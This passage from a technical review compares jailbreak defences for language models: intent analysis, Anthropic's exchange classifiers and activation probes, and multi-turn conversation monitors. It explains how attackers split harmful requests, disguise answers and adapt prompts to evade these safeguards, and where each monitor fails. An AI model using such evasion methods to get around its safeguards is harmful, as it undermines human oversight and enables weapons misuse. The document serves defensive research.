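| Vicuna 13B | 3.05 | 1.03 | 4.01 | 3.97 | 1.34 |

These average harm scores put an upper limit on attack success rates. Guanaco averaged 1.27, so at most 7% of its answers can have scored 5, which Fu and colleagues count as a success. SAID also preserved much more quality than Intention Analysis, which lowered Llama 2's quality score to 2.41 and more than doubled its generation time. However, none of these models can read more than about 4,000 tokens, or roughly eight of SAID's segments. The results therefore provide little evidence about the long prompts for which segmentation would matter most.

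The next table shows average attack success rates for the other four defences, leaving out two attacks on Intent-FT that responded to the defended model.

| Defence | Protected model | Attacks | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent-FT | Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 45.0% | 1.5% |
| Intent-FT | Qwen 2.5 7B | 2 | 59.5% | 4.5% |
| Intent-FT | GPT-4.1 mini | 1 | 86.0% | 0.0% |
| Bidirectional inference | Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 27.5% | 0.6% |
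| Bidirectional inference | Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 30.3% | 0.7% |
| SRD-Guard | Llama 3 8B Uncensored | 3 | over 70% for each | 8.6% |
| SRD-Guard | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 15% to 53% | 0.0% |
| Context Filtering | Vicuna 7B | 6 | 64.7% | 8.0% |
| Context Filtering | Llama 2 7B | 6 | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Context Filtering | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6 | 15.3% | 2.3% |

The table can't be used to rank the defences, because the attacks, the models and the definitions of success all differ. Kim and Harris scored the same attacks under two definitions. The first counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success, and the second used a model trained to detect unsafe text. For one attack on the undefended Vicuna, the success rate was 100% under the first definition and 26% under the second. The table uses the second, which is stricter. Under the first definition, Context Filtering reduced the average success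 rate on Vicuna from 88% to 17%.

Tong and colleagues also tested the defence on conversations. On a collection of attacks written by people, the attack success rate fell from 57.9% to 1.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 53.4% to 0.7% for Qwen3 8B and from 42.7% to zero for Llama 3.3 70B. These results are surprisingly good for a defence whose first check ignores earlier messages. The final message or the answer may often have been enough to reveal the aim. Many attempts using Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation, got past both checks, but the answers had drifted so far from the original harmful goal that they were safe.

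SRD-Guard's good results may depend on careful tuning. Wang and colleagues tested it with different numbers of scoring models against CIPHER, one of the three attacks in their main test. With four scorers, SRD-Guard stopped 85% of the attacks and refused 8% of harmless requests. With five, it stopped 66% and refused 32%. If adding one reasonable model can worsen the results this much, the chosen setting may not work as well on new attacks. Wang and colleagues had also helped to develop another of the three attacks.

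### Harmless requests and added cost

SRD-Guard has the clearest figures for needless refusal. On 300 harmless requests chosen because they sound dangerous, it raised the refusal rate from 5.7% to 8.0% for the uncensored Llama model and from 10% to 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With Intention Analysis, the two models refused 45.7% and 38.3% of the same requests. But a refusal rate doesn't show whether the answers were useful. A legitimate user whose prompt falls in the middle range may get an answer to the most alarming rewrite of their question.

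Yeo and colleagues tested the models on 250 prompts meant to provoke excessive caution, such as a question about how to "smash" an exam. Intent-FT reduced refusals for Llama and GPT-4.1 mini, which suggests that stating a prompt's intent can keep a model from overreacting to an alarming word. Intent-FT had a modest effect on other abilities. Llama had the largest loss, 4.8 percentage points on a test of school-level science, while Qwen matched or improved on its original scores.

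Context Filtering returned all 100 harmless prompts in its test exactly as written, and the quality of the models' answers did not change. Intention Analysis, by contrast, reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of beating a reference model from 90% to 4%. Tong and colleagues report that general answer quality remained high with bidirectional inference, but they did not measure needless refusals. Most of these tests use short questions. None of the five teams measured refusals on long harmless documents with scattered relevant facts, such as the emails about the fair.

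The methods also differ greatly in how much work they add. Intent-FT requires training once on about 600 examples, and the model must then write the intent before every answer. Bidirectional inference adds at most two model calls. Context Filtering increased the time per generated token by 57% for Vicuna and 32% for Llama 2. SRD-Guard rewrites each prompt five times and uses four models to score six versions, producing 24 risk scores. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may need much more hardware than a single classifier.

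### Attacks that respond to the defence

Only Yeo and colleagues report attacks that adapt to the defended model. In one, PAIR, an attacking model uses the last answer and its harm score to rewrite the whole prompt. It had three rounds of 15 parallel attempts for each request. The other attack changed only a piece of text added to the prompt, by trial and error, for up to 1,000 steps. That attack normally aims for an answer that starts by agreeing, but an Intent-FT answer starts with a statement of intent, so the researchers changed the attack to look for refusal phrases anywhere in the answer.

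| Attack | Model | Undefended | Intention Analysis | Intent-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the whole prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 32% | 19% |
| Rewriting the whole prompt | Qwen 2.5 7B | 99% | 89% | 22% |
| Rewriting the whole prompt | GPT-4.1 mini | 98% | 60% | 40% |
| Changing the added text | Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 17% | 7% |
| Changing the added text | Qwen 2.5 7B | 99% | 92% | 49% |
| Changing the added text | GPT-4.1 mini | 63% | 48% | 0% |

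Intent-FT did better than Intention Analysis in every row, so training the model to state intent is more reliable than asking it to. But attacks that had feedback still succeeded much more often than the fixed ones. These figures may also understate the harm, because an attack counts as successful only if a judge gives the answer the maximum harm score of 10. When the attacker rewrote the whole prompt for GPT-4.1 mini, 40% of the requests reached that score and the overall average was 6.5. The other 60% therefore averaged about 4.2, which suggests that many of those answers were not clean refusals.

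Neither attack specifically targeted the intent step. An attacker who understood Intent-FT could judge each attempt by both the final answer and whether the stated intent sounded harmless. Yeo and colleagues also found that someone with access to the model's weights could still disable refusal by altering its internal states strongly enough, although this made its answers about hazardous subjects less accurate.

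The other four defences were tested only against attacks that were not designed to defeat them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that an attacker might optimise prompts against both the intent extraction and the prefix test. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker has no access to the safety mechanisms. Tong and colleagues, and Kim and Harris, used some attacks that revise prompts, but describe no version aimed at their own defences.

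Arguably, intent-based defences should resist adaptive attacks better than most. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (2025) proposes defending against instructions planted in documents by listing every instruction the model intends to follow. Most adaptive attacks add instructions to get around a safeguard, and the list should include those too. But a harmful request split into parts may not need added instructions. Each part can be an ordinary fact or question with an accurate, harmless statement of intent, so the list reveals the attack only if something judges the statements together.

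## Judging the answer together with the prompt

To answer a split request, a model has to put the parts together, and its answer often reveals the whole request. The answer may restate the request or give details that make sense only as a reply to it. A safeguard that reads the answer alongside the prompt can use this evidence even if nothing in the prompt looked harmful. Anthropic rebuilt its main classifiers around this idea after testers got past an earlier system that checked prompts and answers separately.

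### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier system, which Anthropic designed to stop people from using Claude to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers begin with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. It might permit explanations of school chemistry but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training then writes questions and answers of each kind, and the researchers add translated, reworded and disguised versions.

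They used this text to train two guardrails. The input classifier read the prompt before the model answered. The output classifier read only the answer, and after each token it estimated the chance that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate crossed a threshold, the software cut the answer off.

The main target was the universal jailbreak, an attack that reliably gets detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. Anthropic expects that someone seeking a model's help with such a weapon would need to ask dozens of questions over weeks or months, so an attack that works only once is much less useful. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps. The chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Real steps aren't independent and attackers can try again, so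 the example exaggerates the protection.

In the first large test, about 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours attacking a prototype. None found a single method that made it answer all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. The researchers then built a more selective version to block help with chemical weapons. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the success rate of attacks as 86% without these classifiers and 4.4% with them. It also mentions that one universal jailbreak was found in a bug bounty programme, which paid people to break the system. That was presumably a later programme, since Sharma and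 colleagues report no universal jailbreak in theirs.

### Why separate checks missed split requests

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) described two weaknesses in the system. Attackers could split a harmful request into pieces so that the input classifier found nothing to block. They could also have the model disguise its answer, sometimes so that only someone who had read the prompt could understand it. An attacker who did both could leave each classifier without enough evidence to detect the harm.

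Sharma and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and trained the input classifier to block prompts that tried to set up a code. But this made the input classifier the only protection against coded answers. If it missed the code, the output classifier could not interpret the answer.

Let *x* be the prompt and $y_{1:t}$ the first *t* tokens of the answer. The older system intervenes if

$$I(x) > \theta_I \quad \text{or} \quad O(y_{1:t}) > \theta_O$$

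where *I* and *O* are the scores from the input and output classifiers and the two θs are their thresholds. Neither score depends on both the prompt and the answer. An exchange classifier replaces them with one score, *E*, and intervenes if

$$E(x, y_{1:t}) > \theta$$

at any point in the answer. At *t* = 0 there is no answer yet, so the classifier judges the prompt alone. As the model writes, the classifier scores the growing exchange again after each batch of tokens. The software keeps the results of its earlier processing, so the classifier doesn't have to start from the beginning each time.

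Suppose the prompt scores 0.3 and the answer alone scores 0.1, because the answer uses harmless words in place of the real ones. Both scores are below a threshold of 0.5, so the older system lets the answer through. If the prompt shows what the words stand for, the same answer might score 0.9 when the classifier reads it together with the prompt.

Judging the prompt and answer together should also help catch an answer that supplies only the last missing detail of a procedure. Tong and colleagues' second check could miss such an answer because it isn't given the prompt. An exchange classifier is given the rest of the procedure, although it still has to recognise how the detail fits.

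Cunningham and colleagues gave their ordinary input classifier the answer as well as the prompt, instead of training a classifier specifically for this job. They found that scattered requests often become detectable once the model starts to answer, because the reassembled text tends to resemble the ciphers that the classifier had learned to block. Some of the benefit may therefore come from recognising an odd form of writing instead of understanding the combined request. A model that worked out an implied request without writing it out, and answered in plain language, wouldn't produce this cipher-like text, but its answer would usually look harmful on its own.

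Another drawback is that evidence of harm may appear only after the user has seen the beginning of the answer, so the software has to stop the answer quickly. In Sharma and colleagues' test, one apparent universal jailbreak depended on a programming error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer. The classifier is also usually smaller than the model it protects, and the larger model may be able to understand a disguised request that the classifier misses.

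Disguises can also work against attackers by making the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The researchers found little reassurance in this, because the gap between the two suggests that other disguises might preserve more of the model's ability.

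### Thirteen vulnerabilities against two

To compare the two designs, Anthropic paid outside testers to look for universal jailbreaks. With each attack, the testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. Language models marked the answers against a scheme based on what an unguarded model would say, and an answer passed if it earned at least half the unguarded model's marks. The researchers call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if at least six of its eight answers passed.

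Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system (0.0187 per thousand) and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier (0.0088 per thousand). The paper describes this as a 2.2-fold improvement, but the printed rates give a ratio of about 2.1.

With only two discoveries on one side, the true ratio could be very different. If the discoveries were independent random events, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.5 to 19, so the exchange classifier could be twice as easy to break as the older system or many times harder. Even if both systems were equally strong, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about one time in four. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because one skilled tester can find several related attacks.

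The most serious attacks also suggest that the exchange classifier is harder to break than the older system. Four of the 13 vulnerabilities in the older system succeeded on all eight questions, and testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so. It took 100 hours, but one attack is too few to predict how long the next would take.

The older system also protected a different model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4. The classifier would look stronger than it was if Opus 4 refused more of the attacks itself, and weaker if Opus 4 was better at working through disguised prompts.

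Cunningham and colleagues don't think the difference matters much, because Sharma and colleagues had found that the classifiers provide most of the protection. In a sample of queries from that earlier test, about 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding the input classifier reduced the success rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. This is good evidence that a model's own refusals had little effect on these attacks, but it leaves open whether a more capable model gives attackers better answers to disguised requests.

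The classifiers also differed in size. Both systems used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to read prompts, but the older system used a smaller model to read answers. The exchange classifier used Haiku for both, which took about 50% more compute. Sharma and colleagues had shown that larger classifiers are harder to fool, so some of the improvement could come from using a larger model to read the answers. A fairer comparison would test two classifiers of the same size on the same model and show the prompt to only one of them.

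It would also help to count scattered requests separately. The published totals combine every kind of attack, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from catching requests that no single part of the prompt stated.

### Making the check affordable

Anthropic then tried to reduce the compute used by the exchange classifier. A model about a third the size of the main classifier read every exchange and passed only the suspicious ones, roughly a tenth of the traffic, to the main classifier. Many false alarms were acceptable at the first stage because a flag led to a second check instead of a refusal. This cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Most of the saving came from updating the main classifier, which alone reduced compute threefold.

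Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to the cascade, almost exactly the same rate as for the single exchange classifier. But the cascade's testers had different instructions. Anthropic had replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and given testers sample questions with marking schemes.

The smaller classifier still accounted for about 77% of the cascade's compute, because it processed everything. Anthropic replaced it with an activation probe, which works from numbers that Claude has already computed. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that a simple probe could match a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with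 about eight billion for a separate four-billion-parameter classifier.

Anthropic's probes read the answer as well as the prompt, unlike the Gemini probes, so they may catch a split request that Claude pieces together only as it writes. Because the probes read the protected model's internal states, no smaller model has to decode a disguised request independently.

### Training a probe to wait for evidence

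The probe is linear: it applies its learned weights directly to the hidden states, without the small neural network that the Gemini probes use first. For token *t*, the score is

$$z_t = v \cdot h_t + b$$

where $h_t$ joins the hidden states from every layer into one long list, *v* holds the weights and *b* is a constant. During training, the researchers average the scores over 16 consecutive tokens:

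$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

This smoothing keeps one stray token from triggering an alarm, as the rolling means do in the Gemini probes. Much shorter and much longer windows both worked less well. In use, the software keeps a running average weighted toward recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

The second change is in how the probe learns from mistakes. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to make a judgement at every token. Two exchanges might begin with the same harmless words, but only one might become harmful later. If the probe had to predict the final label from the beginning, it would learn to give those harmless words a 50% chance of being harmful.

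The researchers avoid this by weighting the errors. If $\ell_t$ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction at token *t*, the total penalty is

$$L = \sum_t a_t\,\ell_t \qquad \text{with} \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{m} e^{\bar{z}_{m}/\tau}}$$

With the temperature τ set to 1, smoothed scores of −4, −4 and 2 at three points in an exchange give the third point 99.5% of the weight and the first two about 0.25% each. If the exchange is harmful, the probe receives almost no penalty for scoring the opening as harmless. If the exchange is harmless, nearly all of the penalty comes from the false alarm at the third point, which in use would have cut off a legitimate answer.

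In principle, this approach suits split requests well, because the probe can classify each part as harmless and flag the exchange only once the parts have come together. However, Cunningham and colleagues don't test that case separately, and they cut the exchanges in their probe experiments to 20,000 tokens. Their results therefore provide little evidence about a request scattered through hundreds of thousands of tokens.

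The test used about 7,000 recorded exchanges from testers whose work had not contributed to the training data. Each detector's threshold was set so that it refused 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe when it included every layer. It did better than the small classifier from the cascade and almost as well as the main one, although it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Removing either the smoothing or the weighting made the probe worse.

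Averaging the scores of the probe and the main classifier worked better than using either alone. Their errors were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, so each caught some attacks that the other missed. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for the average using the same exchanges on which they tested it, which may slightly overstate the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

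Anthropic also argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate Claude's internal states than its answers. The recorded attacks can't test this, because their creators weren't trying to fool the probe. Kramár and colleagues' probe missed many harmful requests rewritten as stories, which is a reason for caution.

### The production system

In the final design, the probe scores every exchange as Claude answers. If its score crosses a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the software combines the two scores:

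$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

For example, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 give a combined score of −0.25. If the system refused only when the combined score was above zero, the classifier's negative score would prevent a refusal here.

The table compares the four systems. Cost is relative to the older system with separate checks, and the refusal rates come from real traffic.

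| System | Model guarded | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production system | Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

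The paper's "40x" reduction in compute is for the production system relative to the single exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Relative to the older system, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic estimates that the production system would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, so compute is no longer a strong argument against checking every answer.

The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from December 2025, when Anthropic ran the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a "shadow deployment", a trial alongside the live service. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged fewer than one in a hundred of those exchanges. Anthropic describes the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The drop is only about a third when measured against the version of the older system in the table. Both intermediate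 systems had lower refusal rates than the final one.

An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users get the most needless refusals. Most people never ask about dangerous chemistry or biology. Sharma and colleagues found that needless refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions, so the classifier would probably block a working chemist's harmless questions much more often than the average suggests.

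The production system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities in the table, but one discovery is far too few to rank it above the other two exchange-based systems. The evidence for the general approach is better. Together, the three exchange-based systems had eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, a rate 2.3 times lower than the older system's. The same calculation as before gives an interval from about 0.9 to 6.5 for this ratio. An improvement is likely, even though the models, questions and rewards changed between tests.

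### What "no universal jailbreak" covered

Cunningham and colleagues report that testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that gets the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The single high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, must have met that standard on six or seven questions. An attacker who needed only some of the answers could still have used it.

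The claim also covers only this programme's participants. The two-stage cascade had a similar record, with no universal jailbreak that matched an unguarded model's level of detail. Yet a footnote in the paper reports that expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using substantial effort and automated tools. The paper doesn't describe a comparable expert attack on the production system, so that system's clean record may partly reflect who tested it.

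According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, tested several versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before their release. Anthropic says their findings helped it strengthen the safeguards. Outside tests are especially valuable here because Anthropic designed the systems, ran the bounty programmes and chose the questions behind all the figures in the table.

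### Deployment in 2026

Anthropic has since extended the design from weapons to cyberattacks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes a probe that screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a trained classifier. The two scores together determine whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained the classifier on harmful cyber exchanges and on attacks generated by automated testers, with extra weight on long tasks in which Claude acts as an agent. Opus 5 also has real-time classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, backed by access controls, a bug bounty and plans for responding quickly to new jailbreaks. Anthropic believes these measures make the risk of catastrophe "low but still not negligible".

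Starting with Claude Fable 5, released in June, when a classifier detects a restricted use, Anthropic's system passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, instead of refusing it. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. False alarms are less disruptive to legitimate users because they still get an answer.

It also lets Anthropic tolerate more false alarms. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi puts the share of use that falls back to Opus at about 5%, a hundred times the refusal rate measured in December. The two figures measure different things, since Fable 5's classifiers cover biology, cyberattacks and the development of advanced AI models, but the low December rate clearly doesn't describe every later Claude model. Opus 5's classifiers trigger 85% less often than Fable's, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus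 5*.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 said that Fable 5.1's greater cyber ability required a wider safety margin. Fable 5.1's classifiers still block some harmless and borderline uses, but raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. Anthropic reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, though less serious ones may exist.

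SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker announced a jailbreak that used only prompts, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real one. The fallback to Opus 4.8 makes such claims harder to assess, because an alarming answer might come from that model, which would mean the classifier had worked as designed. Anyone testing Fable 5 therefore needs to record which model answered.

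Anthropic now has a further check that runs after the answer is complete. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes a short instruction that has Claude assess the conversation it has just taken part in. The assessment covers whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it could cause, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. This takes little extra compute, because Claude has already processed the conversation and needs to generate only a few more tokens.

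On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Its false positive rate was 1%. That would be far too high for refusing requests, but Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* notes that the system only selects conversations for review and never blocks them. The figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't account for harm that neither detected. Anthropic does report that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that its other methods had missed.

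Self-assessment is appealing for split requests because the model that put the parts together also judges the result. Fu and colleagues found that some models recognised implied requests much more often when instructed to consider the combined information. Self-assessment involves a similar check, with the answer available as evidence. However, the attacker's text is still in the conversation and could influence the assessment, as it can with Intention Analysis. Anthropic acknowledges that the system may miss harmful activity when users deliberately try to get around it.

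## Following intent through a conversation

Anthropic's self-assessment reviews a conversation after it has taken place. Preventing harm during the conversation is harder, because the parts of a split request arrive one at a time and the user gets an answer to each. A monitor has to judge every turn without knowing what the user will ask next.

Suppose a museum hides a prize in one of its 60 cabinets. According to a printed clue, the cabinet is upstairs, is made of oak, holds a clock and has a brass lock. The museum's chatbot may discuss the collection but must not help anyone identify the cabinet. A visitor asks the chatbot four questions, and it answers each in full.

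| Turn | The visitor asks which cabinets | Cabinets that still fit the clue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | are upstairs | 20 |
| 2 | are made of oak | 8 |
| 3 | hold a clock | 3 |
| 4 | have a brass lock | 1 |

None of the questions mentions the prize, and someone who likes old furniture might ask any of them. A monitor that judged each turn alone would pass all four. To do better, it needs to keep track of the earlier turns. The three main ways are to reread the whole transcript at every turn, update a compact list of numbers, or maintain a running summary or risk score.

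### Rereading the transcript

An exchange classifier rereads the transcript if its input includes the earlier turns. The monitor then has all the evidence at every turn, but the cost grows quickly. If each turn adds 500 tokens, a conversation of *T* turns requires the monitor to read

$$500 \times \frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. That is 105,000 tokens for 20 turns and about 2.5 million for 100, although the longer conversation contains only 50,000. A monitor can save its earlier processing and read only the new text, but each new token still has to attend to all the old ones.

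Rereading also brings back the problem of dilution. In *DeepContext*, Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave four language models used as guardrails either the whole conversation or only its last five turns. Llama Guard 4's F1 score rose from 0.42 with the whole conversation to 0.51 with five turns, and GPT-5 Nano's rose from 0.58 to 0.65. The other two models did about equally well either way. But a five-turn window excludes everything older, so the museum's monitor would no longer see the first question if the visitor chatted about the café for a few turns.

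Another approach keeps the whole transcript and makes the model reason about it more carefully. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trains the protected model to write a structured assessment before every answer. The model first lists any signs of manipulation from a set of 11, such as gradual escalation or splitting a task. It then makes the best case for a harmless reading of the conversation and for a harmful one, and rates the plausibility of each from 1 to 10. Finally, it gives a risk score from 1 to 5, and answers fully at 1 or 2, answers cautiously at 3, and refuses at 4 or 5. Considering both readings should make the model less likely to settle on the first one it produces.

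For training, the researchers generated 4,000 attack conversations with five automated attack methods and added 2,400 ordinary conversations and 600 harmless ones on sensitive subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the model assessments. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on 120 new harmful goals with seven attack methods, two of which were not in the training data. The table gives the average attack success rate and the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts that the model answered in full.

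| Defence | Attack success | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, adapted to conversations | 55.1% | 90.3% |
| Red-Queen-Guard, trained on attack conversations | 37.5% | 78.8% |
| STAIR, trained to reason about single prompts | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| TRACE | 14.5% | 93.3% |

TRACE also helped against the two unfamiliar methods, cutting their success rates from 80.8% to 20.0% and from 48.3% to 19.2%. The same training reduced the average attack success rate on Qwen3 8B from 77.0% to 13.8%. STAIR did better against Crescendo, with an attack success rate of 10.0% to TRACE's 14.2%, but it refused or only partly answered almost half of the harmless prompts.

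Those harmless prompts were single messages, so they provide little evidence about false alarms late in a conversation. TRACE found signs of manipulation at almost no turns in harmless conversations, which is encouraging. A harder test would use long, innocent conversations in which the user gathers sensitive facts piece by piece.

During attacks, TRACE gave full answers 97% of the time at the first turn and refused 76% of the time by the seventh. This is roughly the right pattern, but these rates don't establish whether each refusal came before the attacker had learned enough. On top of the rereading, the assessment uses an average of 251 tokens per turn in harmless conversations and 521 during attacks.

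### Carrying a compact state forward

DeepContext avoids rereading. A small language model converts each user message into a list of numbers, $e_t$, and a recurrent network uses it to update a state, $h_t$, that summarises the conversation so far:

$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\,h_{t-1} + z_t\,\tilde{h}_t$$

Here $\tilde{h}_t$ is a proposed new state, and $z_t$ holds a gate between 0 and 1 for each number in the state, which controls how much of the old value the proposed one replaces. The network computes both from the new message and the old state. A classifier then takes the updated state and $e_t$ as input, so it can flag an openly harmful message even after an innocent conversation.

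The state has a fixed size, so checking the hundredth turn costs about as much as checking the first. DeepContext took 19 milliseconds per turn, compared with 43 to 125 for three larger guardrails. (Elsewhere the paper gives 1,430 milliseconds for the slowest of these.)

But the network can lose information permanently. If a gate stayed at 0.2, the part of the state that came from one message would shrink by a fifth at every turn, leaving about 11% after ten turns. A trained network can preserve information by holding a gate near zero, but it has to do so before the messages that make that information important arrive. Nothing about the visitor's first question suggests that a list of upstairs cabinets is worth remembering. DeepContext also encodes only the user's messages, so it has no direct record of what the chatbot revealed.

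Albrethsen and colleagues trained DeepContext on 437,058 conversations, about a fifth of them malicious, and tested it on 210 attack conversations and 800 harmless ones. These are the results for DeepContext and five of the nine other detectors.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Precision | Average turn of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 83% | 86% | 4.24 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 60% | 76% | 5.83 |
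| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 57% | 83% | 5.03 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 55% | 81% | 5.73 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 42% | 65% | 6.09 |
| Qwen3Guard | 36% | 84% | 3.12 |

DeepContext's precision implies about 28 false alarms, or 3.5% of the harmless conversations. Qwen3Guard mostly caught the obvious attacks, so its early detections are less impressive than they look.

The comparison probably makes DeepContext look better than it is. The researchers work for Highflame, the company behind it, and DeepContext's training data included other conversations from three of the test's sources. The attacks also had a median of seven turns and the harmless conversations only four, so a network that carries a state forward could learn to treat length itself as suspicious. Counting the turns was enough to classify every conversation correctly in one public collection of attacks examined in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn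 LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026).

### Keeping a running score

Mishra and colleagues avoided that problem by building a test in which every conversation has eight user turns. Their own monitor reduces the conversation to three measurements. The first, $S_1$, is how far the topic has drifted from the opening. The second, $S_2$, is how much sensitive information the model has disclosed about each person, organisation or place, with nearly complete profiles counting much more than scattered facts. The third, $S_3$, rises if the model has been refusing less often over recent turns. After rescaling the first and third, the monitor adds them up:

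$$R_t = 0.35\,S_1 + 0.45\,S_2 + 0.20\,S_3$$

This score tracks only what its designers chose to measure. The museum visitor stays on the subject of cabinets, learns nothing about any person, and is never refused, so the score would barely change as the number of possible cabinets fell from 20 to one.

It did poorly on the synthetic test too. The researchers held out 240 conversations, half attacks and half harmless conversations on matching topics. The score ranked a random attack above a random harmless conversation only 60% of the time. At a threshold set to catch 90% of attacks, it flagged two-thirds of the harmless conversations. This was partly because harmless conversations about Marie Curie and Alan Turing mentioned more people and places than attempts to build a profile of a fictional person, so they scored as more dangerous.

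A small recurrent network called CRA-Net reads these measurements and several others. On test conversations drawn from a small set of templates, it ranked pairs correctly 99.3% of the time, flagged 0.8% of harmless conversations, and raised the alarm with an average of 1.8 turns remaining. When the researchers had a language model paraphrase the templates and then retrained CRA-Net, it ranked 82.9% of pairs correctly and flagged 42.5% of harmless conversations. A second version, trained to ignore the type of attack, ranked 91.9% of pairs correctly on both tests and flagged 17.5% of the paraphrased harmless conversations.

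Neither version of CRA-Net learned to recognise requests split into fragments in general. Mishra and colleagues trained CRA-Net on four types of attack and tested it on a fifth. When the fifth type was split requests, the first version ranked pairs correctly 34% of the time and the second 26%, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

The published implementation of the running score recalculates its measurements over the growing conversation. It took 73 milliseconds per turn in an eight-turn conversation and 1,743 in one of 128 turns. A small version of Llama Guard took 84 milliseconds to process an entire eight-turn transcript. The score would need incremental updates to have much of a speed advantage.

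A written summary can preserve more than three numbers can, but whoever writes it still has to decide which details matter. In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a small model summarise conversations before two guardrails judged them, which hardly helped. Llama Guard 3 missed 99.8% of harmful conversations when given the transcript and 99.0% when given the summary, while Qwen3Guard's miss rate rose from 78.8% to 81.5%. Both did so badly with the full text that lost detail can't have been the main problem.

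### Which answer completes the harm

Remembering the conversation doesn't settle when to interrupt it. Shen and colleagues define the right moment as the first turn at which the user would have enough information to cause the harm:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \text{Suff}(h_{t-1}, q_t, \tilde{r}_t;\, g) = 1\,\}$$

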